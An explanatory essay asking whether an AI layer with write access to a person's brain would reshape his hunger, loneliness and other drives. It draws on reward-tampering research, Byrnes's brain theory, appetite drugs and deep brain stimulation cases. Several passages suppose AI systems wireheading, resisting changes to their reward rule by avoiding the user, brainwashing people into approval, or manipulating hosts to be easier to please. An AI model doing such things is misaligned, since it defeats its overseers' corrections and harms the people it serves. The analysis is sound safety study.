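The AI researcher Alex Turner has argued that reward is not the optimisation target, a claim that *Two notions of a goal* examines. He means that training a system with rewards does not automatically produce one that has reward as its goal. Suppose an engineer presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is probably processing rubbish and bins at that moment, so the reward strengthens those computations and the robot learns to tidy up. Later it becomes clever enough to understand the button and could press it itself. But pressing it would turn the robot into a system that pursues button presses, which is a bad plan by the robot's current aims because the rubbish would stay on the floor.

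Turner compares this with evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes without making that their goal. He doesn't claim that reward-seeking is impossible, and he thinks some people do value reward for its own sake. Language models learn from human writing before their reward training begins, so they may have thoughts about reward from the start, and training could strengthen those thoughts. Turner conceded in 2025 that he had missed this.

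A contributor to *AGI and Wireheading*, an online forum discussion, makes a similar argument about people. Someone with a family may know that direct brain stimulation would feel wonderful and still be horrified at the idea of neglecting their children for it. Someone already addicted to the stimulation might be just as horrified at giving it up. The contributor attributes the difference to the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures that, on this account, learn which patterns of brain activity have led to reward. A reward therefore has only a weak pull on someone who merely knows about it, but the pull becomes strong once they have experienced it. The contributor concludes that a "baby" AI with easy access to its own reward would quickly become hooked, but answers "maybe, maybe not" when asked about a mature one.

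Engineers can also build this kind of refusal into a system. Hibbard proposed in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that an agent should score its model of the world instead of its raw observations. An agent with an accurate model would then gain nothing by falsifying its observations. Everitt and colleagues analysed a related idea, in which the agent judges its plans by its current reward rule. A standard agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state of the world at step t and Θₜ is the rule in force at that step. The alternative agent, planning at step k, maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ), so it gets no extra reward for making the rule more generous later.

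That removes one reason to tamper but can leave another. If the agent takes into account that a new rule would change its later behaviour, it has a reason to protect the old one. In the grid, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it plans as though the rule will never change, it doesn't avoid the user or step on the tiles, and it collects diamonds as its designers intended.

### Whose values would the layer protect?

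These arguments are about systems that might tamper with their own rewards or aims, whereas a layer that silences its host's hunger tampers with the host's. If Turner is right and the layer never comes to pursue reward, it may still have learned to pursue a quiet hunger signal, much as the robot learned to pursue tidy floors. Silencing the signal would then achieve its goal directly. Even a layer that resists any change to its own aims could keep changing the host's.

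A goal defined by people's feelings has the same problem. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers giving an AI a version of human sympathy, which would reward it for thinking that people feel pleasure. He argues that this reward alone could lead a powerful AI to strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. Such an AI would be pursuing what it cares about, so its present values would give it no reason to stop. Byrnes also considers rewarding an AI for people's approval. He hopes this would encourage the AI to respect their preferences, but worries that the AI might instead brainwash them into admiring it.

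So Turner's reason for expecting the layer not to tamper with the host's hunger holds only if training gives the layer an outcome goal, which training on a hunger signal doesn't guarantee. Suppose the layer has no write access during training and can quiet the signal only by arranging meals. Every meal lowers the signal, makes the host feel full and nourishes him, so a layer with any of the three goals would behave the same way and earn the same reward. Turner makes this point about rewards in general. If the only red object around marks the place an agent must reach, rewarding the agent for getting there equally rewards it for seeking red things.

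The engineers could separate the goals by training the layer in situations where the signal doesn't track food. If they let the layer silence the signal directly and still score it on the signal, silencing will get a full score, and training will favour that shortcut. To favour meals, they need to score something else, such as blood sugar. A layer could then learn to aim for the right blood sugar and put the host on a glucose drip. Byrnes says he doesn't know how to give a brain-like AI a complicated goal described in ordinary language. The goals he thinks he could install are mostly simple, concrete, easy to check or related to people's feelings. If he is right, engineers may find goals about signals and feelings easier to build than goals about outcomes.

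Judging plans by present values is also less reassuring when those values belong to a person. Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward rule can't directly affect the rest of the world, but the host's hunger can, because it sends him to the kitchen. So a layer that judged every plan by his present wants might still have a reason to change his appetite, if the change would make him act in ways that serve those wants.

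A layer's goal might change after training. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes learning what to aim for from acting on what one has learned. A system that stops training before its release only does the second, but people do both at once. A layer that adapted to its host would probably do both too. It might slightly dampen his hunger while adjusting something else, and be rewarded for the weaker hunger signal. It would then be more likely to dampen his hunger again, even if it had never planned to change him.

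The engineers could withhold write access to the person's drives until the layer's aims had settled, as the forum contributor's argument about "baby" AIs might suggest. That would stop the layer from discovering early that it could change the drives directly. But if it had acquired a signal goal from months of ordering dinners, write access would then give it a faster way to pursue that goal.

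## Does the cortex reshape the drives it is said to serve?

Musk's argument rests on one real case, the cortex. If the cortex has always served the drives beneath it without changing them, a smarter AI layer might do the same. Whether the cortex has changed them is partly a factual question, because people have long made plans about their own hunger, fear and lust.

Musk's main example, sex without procreation, does show a clever system working hard for a simple drive. But the system supplies what the drive responds to and leaves out what it evolved for, and the drive cannot detect the omission. A couple who use contraception understand and approve of that omission, but in Musk's analogy the host of a superintelligence corresponds to their lust rather than to the couple themselves.

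Contraception mostly leaves desire as strong as it was, so it doesn't show the cortex reshaping a drive. Other cases come closer.

### What people do to their own drives

Like an AI layer, a person can *satisfy* a drive, *bypass* it by producing the feeling of satisfaction some other way, or *alter* the drive itself.

Recreational drugs mostly bypass drives. Heroin acts on the receptors that the brain's own opioids use, and it can make someone who is cold, alone and in trouble feel warm and relieved. Repeated use also changes the person's drives by adding a new craving, which hardly anyone plans.

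Reappraisal means rethinking a situation to feel differently about it. In a typical experiment, volunteers in a brain scanner look at upsetting photographs and either respond naturally or reinterpret the scene, perhaps by deciding that a woman crying outside a church has come from a wedding. *Cognitive Reappraisal of Emotion* (Buhle, Silvers, Wager and colleagues, 2014) pooled 48 imaging studies and found that reappraisal raised activity in regions of the cortex involved in deliberate control and lowered it in the amygdala, a limbic structure that responds to threats. *Dealing With Feeling* (Webb, Miles and Sheeran, 2012) combined 306 experimental comparisons of ways to regulate emotion and found that strategies like reappraisal had a modest effect, shifting emotion by about 0.36 standard deviations on average.

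This may not alter a drive at all. The volunteer who imagines a wedding changes his belief about the photograph, and his distress changes as a result. An obvious funeral would presumably upset him as much as ever. Craving is a better test because the smoker's belief about what he is looking at stays the same. In *Prefrontal–Striatal Pathway Underlies Cognitive Regulation of Craving*, Kober, Mende-Siedlecki and colleagues (2010) asked 21 smokers to look at pictures of cigarettes and food while thinking about either the immediate pleasure or the long-term consequences. Thinking about the consequences reduced both their reported craving and activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward. The study doesn't show that the craving stayed weaker after they stopped thinking about the consequences.

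Appetite drugs provide the clearest example of an altered drive. Semaglutide imitates GLP-1, a hormone that the gut releases after a meal, and it acts partly on brain regions that regulate hunger. In *Effects of Once-Weekly Semaglutide on Appetite, Energy Intake, Control of Eating, Food Preference and Body Weight* (2017), Blundell, Finlayson and colleagues gave 30 people with obesity the drug for 12 weeks and a placebo for another 12. When participants could eat as much as they liked, they took in 24 per cent less energy on the drug than on the placebo. They also reported less hunger and fewer cravings, and showed less preference for fatty food, so the drug seems to have changed what they wanted as well as how much.

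A larger trial shows how far this goes beyond ordinary self-control. *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults with Overweight or Obesity* (Wilding, Batterham and colleagues, 2021) followed 1,961 adults for 68 weeks, all of whom received counselling on diet and exercise. The semaglutide group lost 14.9 per cent of their body weight on average, and the placebo group lost 2.4 per cent. Weight is only an indirect measure of appetite, but the placebo group gives a rough idea of what advice and planning achieve when hunger doesn't change.

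The drive also came back when treatment stopped, so the drug had suppressed appetite without lastingly changing it. The same team followed 327 of the participants for a year afterward, and those who had taken semaglutide regained about two-thirds of the weight they had lost.

| Case | What happens to the drive | How to sort it |
|---|---|---|
| Contraception | Desire remains, and people satisfy it without having children | Satisfies the drive and bypasses its evolved function |
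| Reappraisal | The feeling or craving weakens for a while | Alters it briefly, if at all |
| Recreational drugs | Pleasure comes without its usual cause, and a new craving may follow | Bypasses drives, then alters them |
| Semaglutide | Hunger weakens while treatment lasts | Alters the drive reversibly |

So the planning part of the mind does sometimes reshape the drives, and doesn't only serve hunger and lust. People who take semaglutide, which reduces appetite, usually do so because they want to be healthier or thinner, although it took an industry rather than a single mind to develop the drug.

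### Byrnes's account of why the drives have lasted

Thousands of years of human ingenuity haven't stopped most people from getting hungry, frightened and lonely. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety, offers the most developed explanation of why. In *Two subsystems* (last revised January 2026), a chapter of his online series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, he sorts the parts of the brain by how they come to do useful work.

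The *learning subsystem* makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain by volume. It includes the cortex, the hippocampus and the amygdala, though most lists place the last two in the limbic system. Byrnes thinks that its output is useless at first and becomes useful only through learning. The *steering subsystem* is the rest, chiefly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, two deep structures that regulate the body. Its rules are largely innate. When the body is short of food, for instance, the steering subsystem produces hunger and starts rewarding the cortex for finding something to eat. A squirrel's cortex and a human's may learn in much the same way, but their steering subsystems reward different things, such as burying nuts for the squirrel and gaining status for the human.

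Byrnes counts Musk among the people who give a similar account, but Byrnes rejects the idea of an old brain beneath a new one. He thinks the earliest vertebrates already had simple forms of both subsystems.

The steering subsystem has no concept of debt, popularity or soy sauce, so it needs some way to respond to them. Asterisk, a magazine that has published a sympathetic account of the theory, explains Byrnes's proposal through the shame a researcher feels after making a mistake in front of a scientist she admires. Nothing innate could recognise an admired scientist. Byrnes suggests that circuits called Thought Assessors make the connection:

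1. The steering subsystem reacts to something it can detect by itself, and the reaction might be fear, laughter or goosebumps.
2. A Thought Assessor receives signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem and tries to predict that reaction.
3. Connections from neurons that improve the prediction survive, and the others weaken.
4. Eventually a learned idea can trigger the prediction, so the steering subsystem can respond to a situation it doesn't understand.

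This also explains contraception fairly well. Byrnes argues in the preceding chapter, *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, that evolution could not attach a reward to the idea of having many descendants, because the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will represent that idea, and some people never form it. Evolution instead attached rewards to simpler things that used to lead to descendants. Once people understood the connection, they could use contraception to get the rewards without having children.

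Byrnes holds that all human motivation, including the love of justice, ultimately comes from the steering subsystem, and this is the part of his theory that matters most for Musk's argument. He gives some of his reasons in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*. If engineers set every reward to zero in MuZero, a program that learns to play games, it would make random moves forever and never develop any goals. In rodents, researchers have found small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that organise parenting and sociable behaviour, just as others organise aggression. Byrnes also accepts the principle, associated with David Hume, that no amount of knowledge about how things are can establish how they ought to be. A cortex that only learned to predict the world would therefore have no reason to prefer one outcome to another.

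If Byrnes is right, someone who takes semaglutide is using his cortex to serve some of his drives against another, rather than opposing his limbic system as a whole. He wants to be healthy, attractive or free of his doctor's warnings, and those wants also grew out of innate rewards. This would explain why Musk has never met anyone who wanted to be rid of their limbic system, since on Byrnes's account that wish could come only from the drives themselves.

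The cortex still has some freedom. In an earlier essay, *Inner alignment in the brain*, Byrnes says it forms explicit goals, such as getting out of debt, that depend on the reward signals but don't follow from them in any fixed way. He thinks these goals can diverge from the signals. A monk who keeps a vow of celibacy or a prisoner on hunger strike may have learned to value something that no innate rule covers, and may pursue it against a drive for years.

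### Where neuroscientists disagree

Byrnes isn't sure whether his hypothesis is mainstream, because few neuroscientists ask outright which parts of the brain learn from scratch. He expects support from modellers such as Randall O'Reilly, who has endorsed the idea for the cortex, and opposition from evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think evolution equipped the mind with specialised mechanisms. Other researchers compare the cortex to a neural network that evolution has already trained, so it can do useful things before it has learned anything.

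The evidence on both sides is hard to interpret. Byrnes cites Blumberg and Adolph, who argued in 2023 that the cortex doesn't control a baby's movements at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. This fits his account, but even a newborn could have learned something in the womb. Neurons in the visual cortex of animals that have never seen anything already respond best to lines at particular angles. This counts against his account, though waves of spontaneous activity in the retina may have trained those neurons before the eyes opened.

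Asterisk calls the theory "far from validated in its details" but finds some support for it. A 2023 study of the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues found a disproportionate share of distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, roughly as one would expect if evolution had put its detailed instructions there. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company. If people have similar circuits, the lonely man's need for friends would depend on a small region that a device could perhaps reach.

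Much of this dispute doesn't affect the comparison with an AI layer. If the cortex has some goals from birth, it doesn't learn all of its goals from the drives. But those innate goals would still have evolved in the same animals as the drives, unlike the goals of an AI layer.

### How much access does the cortex have?

The drives may have lasted partly because the cortex has had very little write access to them. Byrnes's *Inner alignment in the brain* points out that information also flows down from the cortex, and Thought Assessors would give that information a way to affect emotion. Imagining a wedding instead of a funeral changes the predicted reaction, which may calm the feeling. But this doesn't let the cortex rewrite the rule for what is frightening. And because the assessors keep learning from the steering subsystem's actual reactions, a man who told himself every day that he wasn't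 hungry would presumably find it less and less convincing.

Experience can change the drives themselves, by rules that are also innate. Byrnes describes a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes the animal more aggressive after it has won many fights, and one in the rat hypothalamus that increases the appetite for salt after repeated dangerous shortages. If human drives have similar settings, a person could change them by choosing his experiences, though probably slowly and only in the directions the rules allow. An AI layer could also change them through experience, without intervening directly in the brain. For example, it might make a person more aggressive by arranging easy victories for him.

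Drugs let people change their drives more directly. For nearly all of human history, someone who wanted a smaller appetite could only resist the one he had. Once researchers found that semaglutide reduces appetite, many people chose to take it. Two examples, heroin and semaglutide, are too few to establish a law, but they suggest that people have left their drives alone partly because they had no way to change them. An AI layer with write access to those drives would have a way.

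In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the pseudonymous writer niplav, who claims no expertise in neuroscience or AI alignment, worries about the same kind of access. People may have evolved some defences against manipulation through speech, because their ancestors constantly had to deal with it, but nothing comparable would have prepared neurons for a hostile signal from an electrode. niplav doubts that limiting the connection to a few bits and a few brain regions would make it safe, since the brain doesn't divide into sealed modules, and the limits would also make the layer less useful. Read-only access would remove this danger, although an AI could still learn about its host's psychology faster.

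### One body and one history

Also, if the cortex abolished hunger altogether, its owner might starve, and the cortex would die with him. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves without noticing, which shows how much protection an unpleasant drive can give. People whose brains could easily switch off such drives would have left fewer descendants.

An AI layer could avoid this dependence, because its makers could keep a copy, move it to another host or run it without one. A critic of the comparison has argued that evolution kept the two systems aligned by putting them in the same body, so that neither could live without the other, whereas a superintelligence might run a civilisation with no people in it. If so, the layer could keep running without its host or its host's hunger.

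Engineers could try to restore the dependence by making the layer shut down permanently when its host died. A layer that valued its own operation would then have a reason to keep him fed. But this would protect his drives only to the extent that they keep him alive. The lonely man could live for decades without wanting friends. Sharing a body doesn't reliably protect even survival, since people drink and smoke themselves to death even though their cortex dies with them. So this explanation is weaker than it looks, for both the layer and the brain.

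Shared evolution is the remaining candidate, and it covers more cases. Selection could favour a cortex that made good use of fear, lust and the need for company, even where ignoring them would not have killed the animal. But it could do this only for situations that came up often, and our ancestors had no contraceptives or semaglutide. Shared evolution hasn't stopped people from using new technologies to separate a drive from its function. An AI layer would be newer than any of these technologies and would keep finding new ones.

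Companies might claim to repeat the process by improving the layer over many versions and keeping the ones that suit people best. This would be a kind of selection, but its effect would depend on what the companies selected for. If they kept the versions whose hosts complained least and renewed their subscriptions, selection would favor a version that made its hosts easier to please.

### Is the comparison "leaky"?

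niplav has a more basic objection, aimed at the version of Musk's idea in Wait But Why's essay. The essay suggests that the AI would feel like part of the host. When people's stomachs are empty they say "I'm hungry", and they don't blame their limbic system. In the same way, a host would experience the layer's thoughts as his own. niplav calls this comparison "leaky" because the limbic system isn't a more intelligent optimiser than the cortex, with different goals. An AI layer might be exactly that, and the feeling that its plans were his own would not make them serve him.

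Musk's argument from service reverses the comparison by placing the AI above the cortex, as the cortex sits above the limbic system. The more intelligent party then serves the less intelligent one in both pairs, so half of niplav's objection no longer applies. The other half still applies because, on Byrnes's account, the cortex is far more intelligent than the systems that steer it but has no independent goals to set against them. It learned what to want from their rewards. The cortex is therefore an example of intelligence that developed while being trained by a simpler system, not of a powerful optimiser that already had its own goals and then deferred to one.

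The cortex is still a counterexample to the idea that intelligence always takes control. But Musk can't use it to predict that an AI layer will leave drives alone, because the cortex has altered drives when it had the means and another want gave it a reason. The strongest explanation for why it usually leaves them alone is that its own wants came from them, which would not be true of an AI layer by default.

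Engineers might try to train the layer on reward signals from the host's own hypothalamus and brainstem, so that it learns from his hunger and loneliness roughly as his cortex did. Asterisk warns that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not carry over to a superintelligence. A layer with write access could also take a shortcut and produce the reward signals itself, which a child's cortex can hardly do while it learns to want food and company.

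## What happened when brain stimulation changed people's drives?

Doctors can already alter brain activity, though crudely, with *deep brain stimulation* (DBS). A surgeon places thin electrodes deep in the brain and wires them to a battery-powered stimulator under the skin of the chest, which sends out pulses of current. By 2017, more than 130,000 people had had the operation, most of them for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease (Christen and Müller, *The Clinical and Ethical Practice of Neuromodulation*, 2017). Hardly any had it to change what they wanted, but some patients' wants changed too.

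### Rats that worked for current

In the early 1950s, the psychologist James Olds noticed that a rat kept returning to the place where it had last received a brief shock through an electrode in its brain, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999). In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, Olds and Milner (1954) then gave rats a lever that switched on the current. Each press delivered a pulse for three hours, and then the lever did nothing for half an hour, according to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*. When the electrode was in the septal area, just above the hypothalamus, rats pressed steadily for no other reward. When it was at some other sites, they avoided the lever, and at many sites the stimulation made no difference.

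Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reviewed later experiments that measured how strong this new want was. When the pedal delivered no current, a rat that had explored the box pressed it about five times an hour or less. The rate could reach 7,000 an hour when the pedal stimulated the most effective sites. To get more stimulation, well-fed rats crossed a floor that shocked their feet, and they tolerated far more pain than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would for a meal.

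How long a rat kept pressing for stimulation depended on where its electrode was placed. One with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes further forward slowed down much sooner. The rat with the hypothalamic electrode stopped to sleep, but in the popular story the rats eventually died of exhaustion. Alexey Turchin, who has written about wireheading as a risk to civilisation, repeats that story.

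The current also seemed to act on particular drives. At some sites, hungry rats pressed the pedal more than full ones. At one site, a castrated rat pressed when it had enough testosterone and ignored the pedal when it didn't, even at a much higher current. Across 16 rats, testosterone tended to reduce pressing at the sites where hunger increased it, so Olds inferred that the brain has partly separate reward systems for food and sex.

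Psychologists of the time commonly held that a reward is the reduction of a drive, much as Bertrand Russell held that a desire is for whatever ends it. Olds's results count against this. At one site, the current made a rat eat almost 50 per cent more, yet the rat pressed a lever over 1,000 times an hour to get that current, so it was apparently working for something that made it hungrier. Olds allowed that the current might have reached two neighbouring areas, one for drive and one for reward. But the extra hunger was probably real. According to a history published by Caltech, Miller and his colleagues had found that stimulating a "feeding centre" in the hypothalamus produced a genuine drive as well as the movements of eating. An AI layer might therefore reward the person it serves by strengthening a drive as well as by quieting one.

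### Heath's patients

Unlike rats, people can report what electrical stimulation feels like. The psychiatrist Robert Heath began putting electrodes into people's brains in 1950, at Tulane University in New Orleans. The programme lasted three decades and involved about 100 patients, according to Baumeister's *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* (2000), a review of its ethics.

Heath began with inpatients who had schizophrenia. Two died of brain abscesses and others had seizures or infections, but he continued, as The New York Review of Books recounts. To provoke psychosis, his group later gave LSD and mescaline to patients with electrodes, without expecting to help them. Stimulating the septal area gave the patients pleasure but did little for their illness, according to *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders*.

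Heath's most notorious patient was a 24-year-old gay man he called B-19, who had epilepsy and thought about suicide every day. B-19 was in custody on a drug charge when he agreed to take part, so it is doubtful that he consented freely. Heath put electrodes deep in several regions of his brain and gave him a button to control the stimulation. In separate three-hour sessions, B-19 stimulated his septal area 1,200, 1,500 and 900 times, and he protested whenever staff took the button away, according to Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*. He reported pleasure, warmth and sexual arousal.

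Heath hoped to make B-19 heterosexual. Moan and Heath (1972), in *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, described using the arousal to start sexual behaviour with women. B-19 responded to a film that had previously repelled him, and later had sex with a woman Heath had paid, while Heath recorded his brain activity. Heath claimed that the change lasted and that B-19 had a ten-month affair with a woman. A later review of Heath's work casts doubt on this, and the neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein accused Heath of lacking controls and reading what he wanted into the data. The case is reasonable evidence that current can produce arousal, but poor evidence that it changed whom B-19 desired, because he was also under pressure to please Heath, who controlled the button.

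### Pressing without much pleasure

Heath's 1963 paper, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, describes two patients who often stimulated their own brains for reasons other than pleasure. One of them kept stimulating a site that irritated him because it made him feel he was about to recover a memory. A man with narcolepsy pressed a button that stimulated his septal region and made him feel good, as if he were building up to an orgasm. He never reached one and often felt impatient and anxious, according to HedWeb's *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*, a repost of a book by the brain-stimulation researcher José Delgado. He also had a medical reason to press the button, because it relieved his narcolepsy.

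*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes the clearest case of compulsion. A 48-year-old woman had an electrode in her right thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. She could adjust the current herself, and she soon found that it also produced erotic sensations, though not orgasm. The sensations were most intense when she set the current to 75 per cent of the maximum and added short bursts at full strength.

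At the worst point she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and her hygiene. She developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial and tampered with the device to increase the current, even though stimulation had set off a dangerously fast heartbeat several times. Sometimes she begged her family to limit her access, but soon demanded the control back. Over two years she became anxious and almost completely inactive, according to a passage quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008).

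The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson offer a way to understand such cases by distinguishing *liking*, the pleasure of getting something, from *wanting*, the pull towards it. The two usually go together, but they depend on partly different brain systems. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* summarises their view that wanting relies on large, robust circuits that use the chemical messenger dopamine, while liking relies on smaller, more fragile systems that don't need it. Wanting in this sense is an urge, often set off by a cue, rather than a considered judgement that something would be good to have.

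Much of the evidence comes from animals' facial expressions. Rats relax their faces and lick their lips when they taste something sweet, and they still do after researchers destroy most of their dopamine neurons, according to *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption*. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* describes small "hotspots" in rodent brains where stimulation can raise or lower either liking or wanting, depending on the exact location.

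There is less evidence in people, but it supports the same conclusion. In *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism*, Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger (2018) gave volunteers naloxone, which blocks the brain's opioid receptors, and showed them erotic pictures and symbols of rewards such as money. The drug reduced their pleasure in the erotic pictures more than in the symbols. It also reduced activity in reward regions when a reward arrived, but not while the volunteers were waiting for one.

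On this account, the woman with the thalamic electrode may have kept wanting the stimulation long after she stopped liking it much. But nobody measured wanting and liking separately, and she did report pleasure at first.

The distinction between wanting and enjoyment matters for a layer that can read only one of them. If its makers take strong wanting as a sign that the layer has found something good for its host, they would count B-19, who pressed 1,500 times in three hours, as a success, and the woman at her worst too. If they instead treat wanting as a lack that the layer should reduce, it could weaken the lonely man's urge to seek company without changing how much he enjoys it. He would still have a good time if a friend persuaded him to come to dinner, but he would never arrange the dinner himself.

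A layer that read only liking might miss that loss, because each of his rare evenings out would still score well. It could also raise its score by wireheading him. Reading both signals would help reveal these failures but not prevent them, because a layer with enough write access could change both.

### A patient who asked for more

The patients in these cases controlled their own stimulation, but in a case from Tübingen, Germany, a doctor controlled it. The neurologist Matthis Synofzik and two colleagues published the case in 2012, and Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* retells it. The patient was a 33-year-old man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. He already had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a reward region deep in the front of the brain, and they had helped. After a battery change, Synofzik tried different voltages and asked him to rate his well-being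 and anxiety from 1 to 10.

| Volts | Well-being | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | About normal | About normal |
| 4 | 10 | None |
| 5 | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

Synofzik and the man agreed on three volts. The next day the man felt fine, but he asked for a higher setting to be a little happier over the coming weeks. Synofzik refused. He argued that constant rapture might not be healthy and that a person's moods need room to rise and fall with events. The man gave in and went home. He came to a few check-ups and then disappeared.

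If a layer used well-being minus anxiety as its score, it would choose four volts, which scores 10. Two volts scores −3, and five scores at most 3. Raising the voltage would also take very little effort. The system cost about $20,000, and the operation and hospital care cost another $50,000 to $100,000, but once the electrodes were in place, the main drawback of a higher setting was shorter battery life. Most of the cost came at the start, as with damping the lonely man's need for company.

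Some targets work differently. The neurologist Helen Mayberg treats depression by stimulating a small part of the cortex called area 25, which she thinks is overactive in depressed people. During her first operation, in 2003, the patient felt nothing at the lowest contact on the electrode, even at nine volts. At the next contact, half a millimetre higher, six volts brought a sudden calm that the patient compared to the first signs of spring. The calm vanished when the team switched off the current. The lasting benefit in such patients comes gradually over months and involves no euphoria. Mayberg says her treatment removes something painful without adding happiness.

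She also warns that patients will end up demanding more and more current if doctors stimulate their reward systems. The psychiatrist Thomas Schläpfer, who stimulates a bundle of fibres in that system, disagrees. He says that none of his patients has become manic and that too much current has at worst made them jittery, as if they had drunk too much coffee. Both were describing their own patients, and neither view rules out compulsive use by a patient who controls the stimulator, as the woman with chronic pain did.

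### Mr B and Johnny Cash

Brain stimulation can also change a preference that nobody meant to change. Mantione, Figee and Denys (2014), in *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation*, describe a Dutch patient, Mr B, who had had obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. In 2006, when he was 59, surgeons placed electrodes in the nucleus accumbens on both sides of his brain. Within six months, with stimulation and, later, therapy, his score on a standard symptom scale fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild).

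Music had never mattered much to him. For decades he had mildly preferred the Rolling Stones to the Beatles and Dutch songs. About half a year after the operation he heard "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He bought all of Johnny Cash's CDs and DVDs and played almost nothing else for years without tiring. When the stimulators ran down or switched off by accident, he ignored Cash and played his old favourites again.

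This return to his old taste is the best evidence that the current was responsible, because the preference came and went with the stimulation. But the doctors did not switch the device on and off in a planned test, and they can't say exactly how the current had its effect. It might have acted on how the brain finds pleasure in rhythm and tone. It might also have made Mr B more confident, so that he identified with the heroic figure he imagined while listening. The doctors rejected the idea that Cash was a new obsession, because Mr B enjoyed listening and felt no distress when he had to stop.

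He was delighted with the change. The New York Review of Books reports that his wife was glad the compulsions had gone, but she found him tactless with strangers and told his doctors he was no longer the man she had married. Whether he was still himself is a separate question, and a taste for country music is harmless. But a layer that stimulated the accumbens to lift its host's mood might change other tastes as a side effect, and the host might see no reason to complain.

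### What larger groups show

Case reports describe patients who became pathological gamblers, or whose libido rose sharply, after deep brain stimulation (DBS). Doctors publish such cases because they are striking, so the reports don't show how often these changes happen. *Losing Meaning* lists changes in mood, libido and impulsiveness after DBS and notes that researchers still dispute how far the stimulation causes them.

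The best group data come from Parkinson's disease. Eugénie Lhommée and colleagues (2018) analysed a trial that randomly assigned 251 patients either to drugs alone or to drugs plus stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure involved in both movement and motivation. Over two years, scores for excessive behaviours such as gambling and compulsive sex fell on average in the stimulated group and rose in the drugs-only group. Apathy did not differ reliably between the groups.

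The stimulation may have calmed these drives indirectly, by allowing doctors to reduce medication. Drugs that imitate or replace dopamine can cause compulsive gambling and sex, and the average dose fell by 39 per cent in the stimulation group while it rose by 21 per cent in the other group. A few people could also have got worse even if the group improved on average. Mania, for example, is a known side effect of stimulating this region, and in some patients it depends on the voltage.

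Stimulating the accumbens doesn't always make people reckless either. In *Deep Brain Stimulation of Nucleus Accumbens Region in Alcoholism Affects Reward Processing*, Heldmann, Berding and colleagues (2012) gave a gambling task to a 38-year-old man being treated with an implant for severe alcohol addiction. He made more careful choices with the stimulation on than off. So stimulating the same region produced happiness on demand in one man, a passion for Johnny Cash in another and more careful gambling in a third.

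Controlled trials of brain stimulation for depression have had mixed results. Paul Holtzheimer and colleagues (2017) tested stimulation near Mayberg's target in 90 patients. After six months, 20 per cent of those with the current on had improved substantially, compared with 17 per cent of those with it off. Isidoor Bergfeld and colleagues (2016) stimulated a different target in 25 patients and got a better result. They first spent up to a year adjusting each person's settings, and 10 of the 25 improved substantially. Sixteen patients then had periods of real and sham stimulation without knowing which was which, and they were much less depressed during real stimulation. It seems that doctors can change mood this way in some people, but only after a long search for the right target and settings.

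### Devices that adjust themselves

Most of these devices send constant pulses until a clinician changes the settings. A *closed-loop* device records brain activity and uses it to control when or how strongly it stimulates. It is the existing device most similar to an AI layer, because it both reads and alters brain activity without waiting for anyone's instructions.

Katherine Scangos and colleagues (2021) built such a loop for a 36-year-old woman whose depression had resisted other treatments. They placed temporary electrodes in several brain regions for ten days to find out which activity accompanied her worst symptoms and where stimulation relieved them. Fast rhythms in her amygdala were a good marker of severe symptoms, and stimulating the ventral striatum, which includes the accumbens, helped most. The permanent implant monitored the amygdala and stimulated the striatum for six seconds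 when the marker appeared. The team capped total stimulation at about half an hour a day.

The patient's score on a standard depression scale fell from 33 to 14 within 12 days after the device was switched on. Some months later it fell below 10, which counts as remission. A result from one patient doesn't show that the method works in general, and because she knew she was being treated, some of the benefit may have come from hope and attention.

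Rajat Shivacharan and colleagues (2022) also used a loop to target a craving, in two people with severe obesity who regularly lost control of their eating. The implant detected slow rhythms in the accumbens that tended to appear just before an episode, and responded with a burst of stimulation. After six months, both patients reported far fewer episodes and had lost some weight. They had asked for help with a craving they wanted to be rid of. But an AI layer could use the same method, detecting a want and weakening it, to remove the lonely man's need for friends.

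People set the goals for both devices. Scangos's team decided which rhythm counted as a symptom, where the current should go and how much the woman could receive. They also judged success by her symptoms rather than by the rhythm. If they had let the device experiment and rewarded it for quieting the rhythm in her amygdala, it might have learned to do that without relieving her depression.

Regulators have so far approved closed-loop devices for simpler purposes. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration approved NeuroPace's device, which detects the start of an epileptic seizure and tries to interrupt it. In February 2025 the agency approved Medtronic's adaptive DBS for Parkinson's disease. The implant tracks a brain rhythm associated with stiffness and slow movement and raises or lowers the current within limits that a clinician sets.

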